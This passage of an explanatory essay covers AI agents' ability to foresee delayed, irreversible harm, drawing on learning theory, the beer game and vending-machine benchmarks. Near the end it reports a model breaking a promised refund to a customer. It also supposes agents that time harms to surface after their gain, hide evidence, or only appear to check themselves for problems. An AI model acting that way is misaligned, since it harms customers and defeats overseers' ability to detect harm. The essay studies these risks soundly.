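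The second reason holds even if prediction gets much better. Suppose a laboratory carries out 1,000 projects, 20 of which have a serious hidden harm, and it foresees half of those harms and misses ten. A more capable agent that takes on 100,000 projects with the same share of hidden harms must foresee 1,990 out of 2,000, or 99.5 per cent, to miss only ten. If its projects are also more ambitious, past experience will be less useful. But a capable agent could take on fewer or easier projects, so the argument depends partly on what its owners ask for.

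Pinker points out that a faster thinker still has to wait for physical events. If a study takes scientists five years to design and analyse, and the cancers take twenty years to appear, an agent that thinks a million times faster cuts the total from 25 years to 20. While it waits, it can plan more experiments and run them side by side.

### Traps that an agent cannot leave

Most mathematical theory about learning assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, or that someone resets it after each attempt. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which neither is true. An agent must choose between an action that brings high rewards forever and one that brings low rewards forever, with no evidence about which is which. Intelligence doesn't help because there is nothing to reason from.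 Real choices usually come with some evidence, so how much an agent can foresee depends on how much evidence there is.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study *asymptotically optimal* agents, which must eventually act as well as possible from whatever situation they are in, in any environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because it can never rule out that one more attempt would bring the highest reward for ever. If each attempt at a dangerous action has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 per cent. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent will almost certainly end up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

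The proof assumes that no agent can get nearly the highest reward forever in the real environment. It also doesn't establish when the agent would be destroyed. Most importantly, it applies to agents that meet the demanding standard of asymptotic optimality, and engineers don't have to build such agents. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He sensibly never tried it, although this meant he didn't meet the standard.

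An agent that weighs probabilities may also decide to stop experimenting. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of ½. An experimental action gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 after that, and the agent initially assigns a 50% chance that the date will never come. Trying the experiment at the start is worth 0.59 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If an attempt at step 100 fails, the chance that the experiment will ever give a reward falls to about 1 in 103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46. The agent therefore stops, which protects it from traps but may make it miss a valuable discovery.

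Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving exploration to a mentor, such as a pilot or a surgeon. Their agent hands control to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot by watching, and it does this less and less often. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor. But it has to weigh every computable explanation of the world, which no real machine could do. Its owners must also trust the mentor not to cause the disaster. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without recognising the danger.

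In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider how much help a more practical agent would need from a mentor. A low error rate isn't enough, because an agent with a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe at each decision has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand decisions without one. They therefore want the total risk, beyond what the mentor would have run, to shrink towards zero as the number of decisions grows.

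In the worst case, the world contains so many kinds of situation that advice about one does not help with the next. An agent in such a world cannot foresee harm it has not yet observed without constant supervision. If it consults its mentor on a shrinking share of decisions, it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn from examples and if advice carries over between similar situations. Let µ(*x*, *a*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action *a* in situation *x*, and let *m*(*x*) be what the mentor would do there. The second condition is that, for some fixed number *L*,

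|µ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − µ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′).

The agent then follows what it has learned in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones.

In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this to agents that must also do useful work and whose actions permanently change their situation. They compare everything that happens to the agent with what would have happened to the mentor. Under a more lenient comparison, an agent that had fallen into a trap would count as successful if it then acted as well as it could from there. *Where Should Learning Live?* (2026) proves that judging a learner only from the position it has reached can hide irreversible damage.

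The number of questions in the 2025 method grows as *T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup>, where *T* is the number of decisions and *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. For a million decisions, that means 100,000 questions with two features and more than 530,000 with ten, leaving out constant factors. Plaut and colleagues don't consider the method ready for practical use. It needs a mentor, a perfect way of recognising unfamiliar situations and an agent that can observe everything relevant.

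An agent could not have met the last requirement with thalidomide. A woman who had taken the drug in early pregnancy looked just like one who hadn't, so nobody could see the difference that mattered. The theorem also guarantees only that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor. Many doctors in 1958 would have approved the prescription, so an agent that copied them perfectly would have injured the child while still satisfying the theorem.

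Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor. It can act or do nothing, and doing nothing is always safe. An action can gain at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent acts only in situations fairly close to those it knows, and stops wherever the results have been harmful. Over time, its average loss compared with the best possible choices approaches zero. But no method can guarantee this if every situation is far from the familiar ones, because the agent can't learn anything without risking disaster. An AI system doing something radically new could be in that position.

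Liaw and Plaut's agent sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. If results took 270 days to arrive, it would keep acting in a harmful situation until the first ones came in. Theorists who study delayed feedback often leave out irreversibility. In *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026), an agent learns its losses many rounds later, or never if the rounds end first, but it starts each round afresh. A harm like that of DES is both delayed and irreversible.

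### The beer game

People handle delays badly even when they know about them. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that John Sterman of MIT published in 1989, using a classroom exercise called the *beer distribution game*. Four people play the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a supply chain. Each week they fill the orders they receive and decide how much to order, but only the retailer sees what customers buy. Most players wait about four weeks for what they order. Each week, a player pays 50 cents for every case in stock and a dollar for every case owed but not delivered.

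Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that, and nothing else changes. Yet the factories' orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. The 11 teams that Sterman analysed averaged $2,028 in costs over 36 weeks, about ten times the $204 they would have incurred by following a good fixed rule.

Players tended to ignore what they had already ordered. A retailer who is eight cases short orders eight extra, sees nothing arrive and keeps ordering eight more each week. After four weeks, 32 extra cases are on their way. Many players later blamed wild swings in customer demand that had never happened.

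In 2006 Croson and Donohue let players see the stock held along the whole chain, which reduced the swings but did not end them. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated the comparison with language models, running 11 groups of simulated managers for 48 weeks under each condition. It tested how well models imitate people, so a model that over-ordered as people do would count as a success.

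*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) instead treats the game as a test of whether AI agents can manage delays themselves. Some evidence suggests they can. In a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, Carol Long, David Simchi-Levi and colleagues reported that AI agents had cut costs in the game by up to two thirds compared with teams of students. Typical results were weaker, and the models may have learned the game's well-known lesson from textbooks.

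*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested models on a longer business task, running a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order stock and wait for it to arrive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with less money than it started with, and every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some models assumed that goods had arrived on the promised day, tried to stock the machine with products that weren't there, and never recovered.

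Later models did much better. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 ended a simulated year in a newer version of the test with about $8,000 on average, again starting from $500. More capable models therefore seem to handle delays better when they know what they are waiting for, such as a delivery that takes days. Neither test measures whether they can foresee a harm that nobody has described to them, as doctors prescribing DES would have had to do.

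### Foreseeing harm and caring about it

The newer vending-machine test also produced a failure that better foresight would not have prevented. The model's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, which did not account for customers' losses. Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then chose not to pay it, although its written reasoning showed that it remembered the promise.

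A simple rule separates ability from motive. Suppose an action brings an agent a gain *b* and does damage *d* to other people with probability *p*, and the agent gives that damage a weight *w*. It goes ahead if

*b* > *w* × *p* × *d*.

Better prediction changes only *p*. With *b* = 1 and *d* = 3, an agent that counts the damage in full (*w* = 1) stops once it thinks the chance of harm is more than one in three. An agent with *w* = 0.3 goes ahead even when it is certain of the harm, because 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, which is less than *b*. Feedback can't change its decision either, since news of the harm can only raise *p* to 1.

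An agent can behave like this without being built to ignore other people. Many learning agents give less weight to later results, and Cohen and colleagues note that such an agent mostly disregards what happens beyond its *effective horizon*. If it multiplies a result's value by 0.9 for each month of delay, a harm 44 months away keeps less than 1 per cent of its weight. Cancers twenty years away would keep about one part in a hundred billion, even if the agent foresaw every case.

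The theorems about traps don't cover a reckless agent, because they assume that a catastrophe counts as a loss to the agent. Better foresight could even make such an agent more dangerous. The agent could choose actions whose harm will appear only after it has collected the gain, or hide the evidence, which would delay everyone else's discovery of the harm.

An agent may foresee a harm and not care about it, so someone who does care needs a warning in time. Overseers who can read the agent's written forecasts may learn of a harm years before it becomes visible. But a critic in the discussion of *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply to Wentworth, objects that training can reward an AI only for sounding as if it searches its own mind for problems, not for doing so. Overseers therefore need evidence that the agent doesn't control. In a drug trial, for example, someone other than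 the agent should follow the patients and have the power to stop the trial.
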